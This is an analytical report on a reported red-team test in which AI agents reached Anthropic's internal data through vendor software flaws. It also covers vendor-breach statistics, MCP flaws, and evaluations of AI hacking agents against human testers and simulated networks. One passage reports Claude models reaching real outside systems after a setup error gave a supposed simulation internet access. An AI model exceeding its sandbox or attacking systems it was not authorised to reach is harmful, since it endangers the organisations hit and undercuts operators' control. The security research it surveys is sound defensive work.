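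A flaw that exposed the vendor's token store would be worse, because the intruder could then reach the calendars, messages and sales records directly, without going through the transcription tool. If the administrator had approved only what the tasks required, the intruder could use the stolen tokens to see some meeting times, post in a few channels and add junk notes to the sales database, which would be a fairly minor nuisance. With the permissions in the right-hand column, the intruder could read everything the company's employees have written in the chat system's channels.

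In one of those messages, sent last spring, an engineer gave a colleague the password to an IT administration tool. If the password still works and is all the tool requires to log in, the intruder can reach a system that has no connection to the transcription tool.

The company would have trouble noticing much of this. The misuse of the transcript page happened on the vendor's servers, and only the vendor has those logs. The chat system's logs might show the transcription tool reading thousands of old messages in the middle of the night, but the tool is allowed to read messages, so somebody would have to know how it normally behaves. The vendor also can't complete the repairs alone. It can close the flaw within an hour, but a stolen token may keep working until somebody cancels it, and a stolen password until somebody changes it.

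The intruder in this example obtains meeting transcripts, salary details, chat messages and business contacts, which are similar to the data in the Cathedral case. Either one badly connected product or separate flaws in four unconnected products could expose such data.

### Why the number of applications matters

A company with one outside application has to be lucky once a year. A company with forty has to be lucky forty times.

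Suppose each of 40 connected applications has a 2% chance of developing an exploitable flaw in a given year. (The figures are for illustration, since nobody has good data on the real rate.) Each application then has a 98% chance of getting through the year without one. If the applications are independent of each other, the chance that all 40 get through is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 45%. The chance of at least one exploitable flaw is therefore

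1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55, or about 55%.

The same formula gives the results for other numbers of applications and other rates:

| Connected applications | 1% a year each | 2% a year each | 4% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 56% |
| 40 | 33% | 55% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 98% |

Starting from 40 applications with a 2% rate of flaws, halving either the number of applications or the rate lowers the risk to about 33%. Vendors mostly control the rate, but the company decides how many applications it connects.

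AI agents could raise the effective rate by finding flaws that human attackers would not bother to look for. The column on the right is one way to think about this. If the rate goes from 2% to 4%, the risk for a company with 40 applications rises from 55% to 80%.

Real applications are not independent, however, because vendors build them from shared parts, and a flaw in a shared part affects many products at once. In October 2026 researchers found major vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that about seven in ten websites rely on. Wright reports that organizations in many countries, including governments, shut down their websites while they installed a fix. A company with 40 web applications could have had to repair many of them in the same week.

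Shared flaws make it less likely that anything goes wrong in a given year, but more likely that every application is vulnerable at once. If all 40 applications depended entirely on the same component, the chance of a flaw would be only 2%, but it would affect all 40. More realistically, half of each application's risk might come from one component they all share and half from its own code, at about 1% each. The chance of at least one flaw would then be about 34%, compared with 55% if the applications' flaws were fully independent. But there would be a 1% chance each year that all 40 were vulnerable at once, which is a negligible risk when flaws are independent.

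By contrast, break-ins that spread raise the risk. If an intruder at one vendor finds credentials for another, as in the example of the pasted password, one failure makes the next more likely. The simple formula does not include this effect.

Unequal rates matter much less. If half the applications are perfectly safe and the other half have a 4% chance each, the result is 56%, almost the same as before.

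A larger problem is that the 55% refers to exploitable flaws. The chance of a serious breach could be far lower, because somebody has to find the flaw and the application has to hold or lead to something valuable. A flaw in a lunch-ordering app with no connections to other software might expose only lunch orders.

### How common vendor breaches are

The best measurements of actual breaches come from an annual study by the telecommunications company Verizon. Third parties were involved in 48% of all breaches in the latest edition, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports a share of 30% a year earlier, and Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives 15% for the year before that.

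The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon points out that this period predates the strongest current AI models. Those models therefore did not drive the increase.

Verizon has defined third-party involvement broadly, including both break-ins at a vendor and cases where an intruder used a flaw in software that the victim bought and ran on its own machines. A hospital that failed to install a vendor's update for six months might count, although its problem has little in common with Anthropic's. The data also come from police, emergency response teams and firms that investigate breaches, so they probably lean toward incidents bad enough for somebody to call for help. The 48% figure is a share of breaches, so it does not give the chance that a particular company will have one.

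Still, a rise from 15% to 48% is too large to dismiss as an effect of the counting method, and several well-documented cases show how third-party software can provide a way in.

### The theft of the Drift tokens

In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens to copy customer records from hundreds of companies. The tokens came from Drift, a chatbot for company websites that belongs to the sales software firm Salesloft. Many companies that used Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales records, so that Drift could add conversations with website visitors to the right records.

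Salesloft, with help from the security firm Mandiant, found that intruders had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June. The intruders then reached Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens that Drift held for its customers. From August 8 they used these tokens to export records from the customers' Salesforce accounts, and searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce canceled the tokens on August 20. Google's researchers estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected, including well-known security companies.

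Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid. The theft did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce or on tricking the victims' employees. According to Expert Insights, Verizon's 2026 report treats the incident as a textbook example. The case does show most of how such thefts work: one vendor held many customers' tokens, the permissions were broad enough to export whole databases, and the exported records contained passwords.

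Intruders often have plenty of time to use what they find. Security Management reports that organizations take a median of 94 days to fix leaked secrets, such as passwords and tokens, found in GitHub repositories.

The Drift case is the closest parallel to what Stamos described, but the Drift thieves took data from hundreds of organizations and meant to use it, whereas Cathedral was testing a single organization.

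### Vercel and Mythos

An outside tool used by a single employee can give intruders a way into a company. In April 2026 the cloud development platform Vercel disclosed a breach of its internal systems. The intruders had come through Context.ai, an outside tool that one Vercel employee used, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Hackers later claimed to have stolen customer credentials from Vercel and offered the data for sale.

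Such cases are hard to prevent with a list of approved vendors, because employees try out new tools all the time, and a company may have more connected applications than it knows about. Verizon reports that the share of employees who frequently use AI tools at work rose from 15% to 45% in one year, and warns about tools their employers never approved.

Anthropic had its own vendor incident the same month, when a Discord group got access to its restricted Mythos model. Imbryk Gazette's *The Sovereign* (2026) states that roughly 40 corporate partners had permission to use the model, and quotes Anthropic's statement to Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to the news aggregator daily.dev, the group guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic usually used. A specialist quoted by Security Magazine said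 the group needed a contractor, a URL pattern and a guess on the first day.

Anthropic said the incident had not affected its systems. Using a model over the internet is much less serious than copying its weights, because the user gets no copy of the model and the company can cut off access. No account mentions a hidden flaw in business software, so the case does not show that Anthropic's sales or HR tools were weak.

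It did give Anthropic a warning, about six months before Cathedral's report, that outsiders could reach something valuable through a vendor. Anthropic has not said whether it responded by reviewing all of its vendors, as a company reasonably might.

### The flaws in software built on MCP

Anthropic also supplies technology that other companies use to connect their applications. In November 2024 it introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI assistants work with other software, for example to read files or look up an order. It gave the standard to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. A small program called an MCP server handles requests between the assistant and the other software, so it is essentially an integration with an AI model at one end.

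*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that the security firm Alt Security reported in programs of this kind in November 2026. One was in an MCP server for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company. The researchers got around some of the server's authentication checks and performed unauthorized operations in a test account. AWS confirmed the flaw in a bulletin on October 27 and recommended that users upgrade. Three more flaws, in a tool that connects assistants to code repositories, could expose confidential code and login credentials, depending on how a company had set up the tool. A flaw in Ruflo, an open-source AI platform, could expose private networks in some configurations.

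Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security named publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately still had no fix.

The researchers ran controlled tests and did not report a break-in at Anthropic. No outlet connects their results to the Cathedral case. The results matter here mainly because they concern new integrations that companies are adding very quickly. Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, told Newsweek that almost every company now has its own MCP server. Hen sells security testing and has an interest in the problem being large, but even if "almost every" is an exaggeration, each server adds a connected application to the calculation above.

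### Who is responsible

Stamos, who called the problem general, also said Cathedral's findings exposed shortcomings in how Anthropic manages its outside software vendors. Tangermann attributes a similar criticism of AI developers as a group to "experts," but Stamos is the only expert any of the outlets name.

Stamos's two views are compatible, because some companies can handle a risk badly even if every company faces it. The outlets don't report what he thinks Anthropic should have done differently. He could have meant that it used too many vendors, chose poor ones, gave them too much access or didn't watch them closely enough. His employer, Cognition, sells AI coding tools, as Anthropic does, so he is not entirely disinterested, though his criticism is mild for a competitor.

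The coverage includes no public reply to him from Anthropic. Graham called Cathedral's approach "unusual and out of scope" because it went through third-party products. His objection is about the rules of the test, since a company generally cannot authorize attacks on somebody else's servers, and it doesn't settle who should have prevented the access.

Whether Anthropic could have kept the agents out depends largely on which product held which data. A payroll product has to contain salaries, so if the agents got the salary details through a flaw in one, no change to its permissions would have helped. Anthropic could only have picked a different vendor, and it would have had to do so without knowing about the flaw, which nobody had found yet. A sales tool, however, can do most of its work without reading internal chat messages. If the agents reached Slack messages about advanced models through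 a sales tool, somebody at Anthropic had probably approved more access than the tool needed, and Stamos's criticism would be hard to answer.

The Drift case offers some evidence that customers can limit the damage from a vendor's failure. Okta, which makes login software, was also a Drift customer. It said the thieves tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed, because Okta had set the account to accept connections only from certain internet addresses.

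*Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, recommends that customers require a second proof of identity at login, remove inactive accounts and write security requirements into vendor contracts. This advice is sensible, but a second proof of identity usually does not prevent the use of a stolen token, and a contract can make a vendor pay for a breach without making its programmers any better at spotting mistakes.

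Choosing vendors carefully is also difficult. A customer can send questionnaires and read an auditor's report, but these mostly describe the vendor's procedures, and the customer rarely learns from them that one page out of hundreds lacks a check. Large customers can demand more, such as an independent test of the product before they sign. Anthropic was probably in a good position to do so, because few software vendors would want to lose such a large customer. Matthews puts its valuation at its stock market debut in November at approximately $2 trillion.

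Jacob Coxon, the employee who resigned in September, would apparently go further. Coxon wrote that technology this dangerous should not be launched from a private company's Slack channels, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic could build its own tools, and it says the software it makes held out for several days while the vendors' products did not. But one test is weak evidence. An in-house payroll system would need maintenance and would have its own flaws, with no other customers to find them first. Most companies couldn't realistically build their own tools anyway.

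Only the vendor can correct the code, keep customers' records apart and protect the tokens it stores. Most vendors also run the software themselves, so customers can't install fixes. But the AWS flaw was in an MCP server that customers run themselves, so AWS had to write the fix and each customer then had to install it.

The blame can also extend to whoever designed the parts that a vendor builds with. Hen says the flaws Alt Security found came primarily from how developers had used MCP, not from the protocol. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post about another security firm's earlier findings, blames the design. It concedes that 915 copies of LangFlow, an AI tool meant for local use, ended up on the public internet because the people who installed them made a mistake. But the makers of Flowise, a similar product, had tried to filter out dangerous requests, and the filter failed.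 The post argues that no filter will work as long as the underlying design allows one program to launch any other.

The two accounts concern different flaws, so both could be right. Where the fault lies matters because MCP software is widely used. According to the same post, people have downloaded Anthropic's MCP software kit for the Python programming language 73 million times, and more than 32,000 code repositories depend on the wider family of MCP software. A change in one place would protect many products if the design is at fault, but if the developers are, thousands of them have to find and fix their own mistakes.

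Hen says the industry as a whole is choosing quick adoption over security, and does not blame any single company or AI lab. That is probably true, but it is also a convenient conclusion for everyone involved. Responsibility in the Cathedral case is fairly clear. The vendors are responsible for the flaws, and Anthropic is responsible for how much data those flaws exposed, except where a product needed the data to do its job.

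The vendors also have a duty to warn their other customers, who use the same products and don't know that someone got into Anthropic through them. Cathedral says it notified the vendors, but none of the outlets reports whether they have passed the warning on.

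## How much of the result was due to AI agents

A flaw in a vendor's product can let in a person as easily as an AI agent, so Cathedral's success does not by itself show that its agents made much difference. The coverage tends to run three claims together:

1. AI agents took part in the search.
2. The agents made it faster or cheaper than it would have been for people.
3. The agents did something that people could not have done.

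AI agents very probably took part. They plausibly also saved time or money, but the reasons to think so come from other tests and attacks, because Cathedral has published no comparison of its agents with people. Nothing public about this case shows that the agents did anything a skilled human tester could not have done.

### Whether agents took part

Only Cathedral says that agents did the searching, and it sells AI security tools, so it has an interest in people believing that. But it would be odd for such a company to do the work by hand, and by October 2026 it was no longer remarkable for an AI model to break into a real organization. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed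 credentials.

Nobody meant to attack anyone in the four incidents that involved Claude. Anthropic explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake connected them to the open internet. If models can get into outside companies without anyone intending it, a startup can presumably direct them to do it.

But "took part" could mean anything from running tedious checks for a person who does the thinking to doing all the work after a person types in a company's name. The press accounts also disagree about who entered Anthropic's systems. According to Abdullahi's headline, the agents breached them. According to 凤凰网, Cathedral's agents found the paths and its researchers entered the systems. If 凤凰网's wording follows the draft closely, people may have done the last step themselves, but a journalist's wording is weak evidence for this.

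### The 12-hour figure as a measure of ability

No human team has publicly attempted the same search, so there is no human time to compare with Cathedral's figure of less than 12 hours. A good tester might have needed anywhere from an afternoon to a month.

The figure also depends on whether the measured time includes the several days of failed attempts that Anthropic describes. The table uses three or five days only as examples.

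| What the clock includes | Elapsed hours |
|---|---|
| The successful search only | 12 |
| Three failed working days of 8 hours, then the search | 36 |
| Three failed days around the clock, then the search | 84 |
| Five failed days around the clock, then the search | 132 |

If agents made the failed attempts, 84 hours is probably a fairer total than 36, because agents can work day and night. If people made them, Cathedral could make the flattering claim that its agents succeeded in half a day after its staff had failed for days. That comparison would still be unfair, because the staff would have been attacking Anthropic's own software and the agents an easier target.

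The three days of failed attempts may also have helped. Anyone who spends that long probing a company's systems is likely to learn something about which vendors it uses, and knowing that makes a later search shorter.

Elapsed time also doesn't show how much work was done in parallel. Ten agents running for 12 hours do 120 hours of work, which would take one person three 40-hour weeks. Cathedral has not said how many agents it used or what instructions its staff gave them while they were running.

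A short search is equally consistent with very capable agents and with mediocre agents looking for a flaw that was easy to find. Telling these apart requires evidence from controlled tests.

### A contest between agents and people

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) is the best direct comparison. It compared ten human professionals with several AI agents at penetration testing on a large university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Each person received $2,000 and an account with a student's permissions, and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor assigns tasks to other AI agents and a separate module checks each finding before submitting it.

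The researchers scored every valid finding for severity and technical difficulty. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but they counted only the first 10. The better of its two versions came second overall with 95.2 points, behind one person with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine. It submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid. The other version, which used only OpenAI's GPT-5, also submitted 11, but only 6 were valid, and it finished behind five of the ten people.

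This is decent evidence that agents could already compete with professionals, but it is weaker on cost. The researchers estimated that a professional tester costs $60 an hour. The version of ARTEMIS that beat nine people cost $59 an hour to run, so it saved almost nothing. The version that cost $18 an hour was about as good as an average participant. In 2025, a buyer therefore had to choose between an agent that was better than most testers and one that was much cheaper.

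The study also comes closest to showing agents doing something people could not. One old server used such outdated encryption that modern web browsers would not open it. Both versions of ARTEMIS, which work without a browser, got in, while the human testers gave up. Calling this superhuman would be a stretch, since people can also work without a browser and the testers didn't think it worth the trouble. But eight of the ten people found a serious flaw that required clicking through a graphical interface, and ARTEMIS missed it.

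The researchers gave ARTEMIS hints, some more detailed than others, about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With these hints, it found each flaw at least once. They concluded that ARTEMIS had less trouble exploiting a flaw than recognizing where one might be. If Cathedral's agents had a similar weakness, then a person who told them to leave Anthropic's own software alone and look at its vendors' sales tools would have contributed a good share of the result with that one instruction.

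An agent's capability also depends on the software around the model. When the researchers ran GPT-5 inside Codex, an OpenAI tool for programmers, it stopped after less than 20 minutes and beat only two of the ten people. So even if Cathedral named the model it used, outsiders could not tell from the name alone how capable its agents were.

The university was a real network with real users, but its IT staff knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally have blocked. The rules also put outside vendors and cloud providers off limits, so Lin and colleagues could not test the kind of route Cathedral took. Two runs of one agent are also a small sample.

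The models are also old by now. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in early 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year.

### Simulated company networks

For newer models, the best evidence comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practicing attacks. One called The Last Ones imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. To complete it, a model must carry out a 32-step attack that ends with stealing data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as grouped into nine milestones, so a model gets partial credit for how far it gets. AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight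 Models on Cyber?* that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the whole attack.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the earlier test. By the end of the year that test was too easy, and AISI had spent five months building a harder one called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the new test as better secured, with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

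| Simulated network | Model | Runs completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

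These results make Cathedral's claim easier to believe. If a model can typically get through a hardened simulated network in 15 hours without human help, agents might well find a way into a real company in 12. The cost of $168 would pay for less than three hours of a human tester's time at $60 an hour, though AISI has not timed people on Zero Energy. Cathedral can't have used the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra in its October test, however, because OpenAI only launched it in November.

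These simulations differ from a defended company in ways that mostly make the model's task easier. On The Last Ones, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Zero Energy had stronger controls, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public version will do. Anthropic, by contrast, had monitoring that flagged at least part of what Cathedral was doing.

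Simulated networks also vary a lot in difficulty. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes two. In one session with no defender present, a single AI attacker could take over a simulated technology company whose network had reused passwords. Attacking a simulation of two critical infrastructure organizations took several sessions, most of which ended in only a partial takeover.

These networks have little in common with a vendor's sales software. Tests of whether agents can find flaws in ordinary commercial products are closer to what Cathedral did, and their results are more mixed. The AI security company Irregular gives models a goal to achieve against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

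The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the break-in, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). A cheap piece of extra software then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. The results came out in early September, about a month before Cathedral reported its findings, so Cathedral may not have needed the strongest model available.

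### Real attacks that used AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage operation in which a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organizations. According to Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Anthropic's Logan Graham later told Congress that the model did an estimated 80–90% of the work people would previously have done. He said a human operator chose the targets and gave general direction, and people stepped in only four to six times to make critical decisions. According to Anthropic's announcement, the attackers got into only a small number of their targets.

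Agents can do most of the work in a serious attack, but their share of the work doesn't measure how much of the result was due to them. A person who made six decisions in a month did very little of the work, but if one of those decisions was to stop attacking the company directly and try its vendors, it may have mattered more than everything the model did that week.

Lee also estimates how much faster AI is than human intruders, but the figure has several problems. Human intruders need 60 to 79 minutes to get from their first entry to other machines on the network, and Lee calculates that AI does comparable steps 120 to 158 times faster. Lee then says that the SANS Institute, a security training organization, halved those values to be cautious and published a speedup of 47 times. Half of 120 to 158 is 60 to 79, so the published number doesn't follow from the calculation. More seriously, the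 calculation compares software in tests with the average pace of real criminals, who may have taken breaks. It also covers what happens after a break-in, whereas Cathedral timed the search for a way in.

The account of the 2026 campaign against business websites includes a count of failures, which Cathedral's report lacks. Yildirim, citing Reuters, writes that a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents powered by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against more than 1,200 websites. The agents got into more than 100 of them over several weeks. It is unclear how much data was stolen, if any, or how much of the work the hacker did personally, but one person could hardly have worked through 1,200 sites by hand in that time.

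That is a success rate of roughly 8%. At that rate, somebody who tried a single target would probably fail, while somebody who tried a dozen would have about a 65% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.917^12 ≈ 0.65). Small business websites and an AI company's vendors are different kinds of target, so the real rate for Cathedral's agents could be far higher or lower. But the number of targets still matters, because Cathedral's result is impressive if it tried only Anthropic, while ordinary agents with ordinary luck would be enough to explain it if Anthropic was one of a dozen targets.

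Low prices make a campaign like this practical. AISI estimates that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker who needs only one success in twelve can use a mediocre agent.

The case most like Cathedral's is the ethical hack of OpenAI in September 2026, which exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. According to 凤凰网, the hackers broke in with the help of Claude and warned that the AI industry was not ready for the security risks of its own technology. "With the help of" suggests that people led the work, but the reports don't describe how it was divided. In both cases, outsiders used AI to get into a leading AI company, and it's unclear how much of the result was due to the AI.

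### Cheap searches or an easy flaw

A skeptic can explain the Cathedral result without crediting the agents. The vendors' software had a security hole, and someone looked and got in. On this reading, it didn't matter that the tools were agents, and mentioning them is just marketing.

Findings from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) support the skeptic. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency found that recent AI-assisted attacks used no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave attackers no capability they could not have had already. The models that reached real systems over the summer also relied mostly on basic weaknesses.

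The same agency nevertheless reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and said the technology was making attackers faster and more persistent while lowering their costs. As recently as late September, Martin wrote that nobody had observed an increase in attacks comparable to the record number of fixes that software makers were issuing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that the risk has grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find long-tolerated flaws on an enormous scale.

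Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a similar account from companies that tried the strongest models early in 2026. They saw the main gain in speed and scale, and a Cisco executive said the models worked best when experienced security testers used them. An executive at the security firm Zscaler said that models were uncovering problems "humans have not found for years, decades". But people may have missed those problems because nobody paid them to look, so the age of the problems doesn't show that only a machine could find them.

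Most attackers would not spend three months searching one company's software suppliers, but many would do it if it took one night. As a rough calculation, suppose a company uses 40 outside applications and a proper search of each takes 12 hours. One human tester at $60 an hour would need 12 working weeks, at a cost of $28,800. Agents could search all 40 at once and finish by the next morning. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, $168 per run, this would cost about $6,700, though a vendor's product might cost far more or less to search than a simulated network.

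This makes the skeptic's explanation incomplete even if every flaw was easy. An easy flaw does no harm until somebody looks for it, and agents greatly increase the amount of searching. There is also a modest reason to doubt that the flaws were very easy. Many companies use the affected products, so another researcher or a criminal might have found obvious flaws first, and Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else exploited them. However, a vendor could have introduced the flaw the week before the test, leaving others little time to find it.

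The better general explanation is therefore that searching now takes little effort. Whether this also explains Cathedral's result depends on facts that only Cathedral has. If its staff already suspected a particular vendor and pointed the agents at it, the agents saved them only some routine work.

### What would settle the question

Someone with Cathedral's logs could mostly determine how much of the result was due to AI agents. The logs should contain every instruction Cathedral's staff gave, with the time, and the actions each agent took. They would show how many agents ran, which failed, who first suggested looking at the vendors, and whether an agent found each flaw by itself or a person recognized it in the agent's output. Anthropic's and the vendors' records could confirm some of the times, but not who or what was sending the requests.

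To learn how people would have done on the same targets, which logs cannot show, the vendors would have to restore the unrepaired versions of their products on isolated machines and have human testers search them. They would need several testers, because one could easily miss a flaw that another would find in an hour. The ten professionals on the university network found 49 different flaws between them, and most of those were each found by only one or two people. The testers would need the same starting information as the agents, and no hint that anyone had already found something.

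Cathedral would also have to run its agents again, preferably ten times or more, because one success could be luck. Half of the runs could start with only Anthropic's name, and the other half could include an instruction to look at its vendors. If the agents succeed only with the instruction, the person who wrote it deserves much of the credit. If they succeed either way while most of the human testers fail, Cathedral would have good evidence that its agents were better than people at this search. If the testers get in within a few hours, the flaw was easy to find, and the agents contributed by making the search cheap enough for someone to try it.

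Repeating the search would require the vendors' cooperation and some money. Publishing the instructions with the vendors' names blacked out would require neither.

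## What was reached and how much harm it could do

How serious the break-in was depends mostly on what data could be reached through the flaws, and the two companies describe that data very differently.

| Data | Cathedral's draft, as the press relays it | Anthropic's statements, as the press relays them |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | Within reach | No mention |
| Salaries and job offers | Within reach | Confirms access to HR systems, without describing the contents |
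| Slack messages about advanced models | Within reach | No mention |
| Customers' and partners' business contacts | No mention | Confirms |
| Basic user account records | No mention | Confirms |
| Customers' messages to Claude and its responses | No claim | Denies |
| Source code and model weights | No claim | Denies |

### How both lists can be true

The lists hardly overlap, but they don't contradict each other. Anthropic names sales, HR and IT systems, while Cathedral names what its agents could find in them. Companies keep salaries and job offers in HR systems, so both lists may be describing the same thing there. Sales teams often record their calls, so a sales system could hold meeting transcripts. Slack is harder to match to Anthropic's list, but a company might count its chat service as an IT system, and other tools can hold copies of chat messages.

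Anthropic's list also looks incomplete. Yildirim writes that the access covered systems "including" the contacts and account records, which are among the least sensitive data one would expect to find in sales and HR software. Anthropic may have picked them because they sound harmless, or because they were all it had confirmed by then.

Its denials are narrow too. It says Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, which leaves open whether Cathedral reached employees' conversations with each other. On code, Yildirim writes that "source code" was not reached, but 凤凰网 mentions only the code of the AI systems, which would leave out code for internal tools.

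The most important gap in Anthropic's reported statements is that the company neither confirms nor denies that Cathedral could read Slack messages about its advanced models. If the claim were false, Anthropic would have had good reason to deny it, as it did with the weights. Its silence is therefore modest evidence that the agents could reach at least some of those messages, though the company may have told the Post more than the other outlets reported.

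It is also unclear whether the "user account records" belonged to people who use Claude, in which case there might be a great many, or to employees with a login for some IT tool.

### What an intruder could do with business data

A list of business contacts is most useful for fraud. A swindler could email someone in a customer's accounts department, posing as a person they know at Anthropic, and give new bank details for the next invoice on a real contract. Names and email addresses are often public, but the stolen list also shows which companies are customers and which employee handles each account. Those details make the email much easier to believe. If one in a thousand of Anthropic's roughly 11,900 largest customers paid a single fake invoice for $20,000, the swindler would make about $240,000.

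Basic account records allow a cruder version of the same trick, such as a fake warning that someone's Claude account is about to close. The harm to each person is usually small, so the total harm depends largely on the number of records.

Meeting transcripts are more sensitive because people say things in meetings that they would not put in an email. A rival who reads a sales call can learn the lowest price Anthropic will accept and offer slightly less. The customer on the call may have described its own unannounced plans, so a leak could also harm a company that had nothing to do with the flaw. In early October Anthropic was weeks away from filing to sell shares. From some transcripts, a thief could have learned about its revenue, or about large orders it had placed with publicly traded suppliers, before investors did. Transcripts also show who asks whom for what, and how they word it, which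 helps an impostor pose as someone's boss.

Details of salaries and job offers are most useful to recruiters. A competitor that has seen Anthropic's unsigned offer to a researcher can quickly make a slightly higher one, instead of guessing and risking an offer that is too low or far too high. The data could also cause quarrels inside the company if employees learned what their colleagues earn.

Salary figures could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach, such as someone on a sensitive project who earns much less than their colleagues, though they are poor material for blackmail. Home addresses, visa details or family information would be far more useful to it. HR systems often hold this information, but neither company has mentioned it.

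Slack messages can do damage even when they contain no technical secrets. In March 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, apologized publicly for a leaked Slack post that criticized the Pentagon and a rival's deal with it, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon and OpenAI* (2026). The post came out on the day the Defense Secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a bad time for another quarrel. That leak, however it happened, involved one message, while an intruder with access to a busy channel could choose from thousands.

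### Why model weights are different

Stolen weights would be a far greater loss than any of this. Anyone with a copy and enough chips could run the model as often as they liked, without an account. Separate software on Anthropic's servers, which screens questions and answers, provides some of the protection against misuse, and a thief would leave it out. Further training could weaken the model's own refusals. Nobody could recall the copied weights, whereas Anthropic can cancel a stolen access token and an employee can change a stolen password.

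Weights are easier to defend in one respect, because they are so large. Suppose a model consists of a trillion numbers that take up two bytes each, or 2 terabytes, and a company's 5,000 employees each write 50 chat messages of 200 characters on each of 250 working days. A year of their messages comes to about 12.5 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, copying the weights would take about 44 hours, and copying the messages about 17 minutes. These figures are invented, but the gap would be large with any realistic ones. A security team has a decent chance of noticing a transfer that lasts two days, but could mistake a 17-minute one for a routine backup.

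Written research discussion can still be well worth stealing. Weights give a thief one finished model, which will soon be out of date, while a lab that learns how Anthropic trains its models can use the methods on its own next model. Records of failures are valuable too. If researchers spent two months on an idea that didn't work, a rival who reads about it saves that time and computing power.

Anthropic treats such knowledge as sensitive. A list of planned security controls that it published in October 2024 is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One of them would restrict employees' access to training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for a training run. Anthropic also limits who sees its full Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Until July 2026, they were to go to all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling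 Policy* (2026) now requires the company to show them to at least 200 employees. The policy's stated reason is that some of the information may be sensitive enough to justify keeping it from most staff.

"Slack messages about advanced models" could cover anything from a rescheduled launch meeting to the settings of a failed training run. Most workplace chat is closer to scheduling. Even the training settings may be hard to follow without the documents the researchers had open at the time, and a reader would still need a great many chips to use them. If Anthropic's internal restrictions work as intended, the most valuable material should be in places that a sales or HR tool can't read.

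### The fear of espionage

Officials in Washington worry mainly about this kind of knowledge. Yildirim reports that they fear Chinese hackers could use Anthropic's trade secrets to replicate its models and perhaps surpass them. Tangermann quotes the unnamed Trump administration official as saying that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could get in, then "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind."

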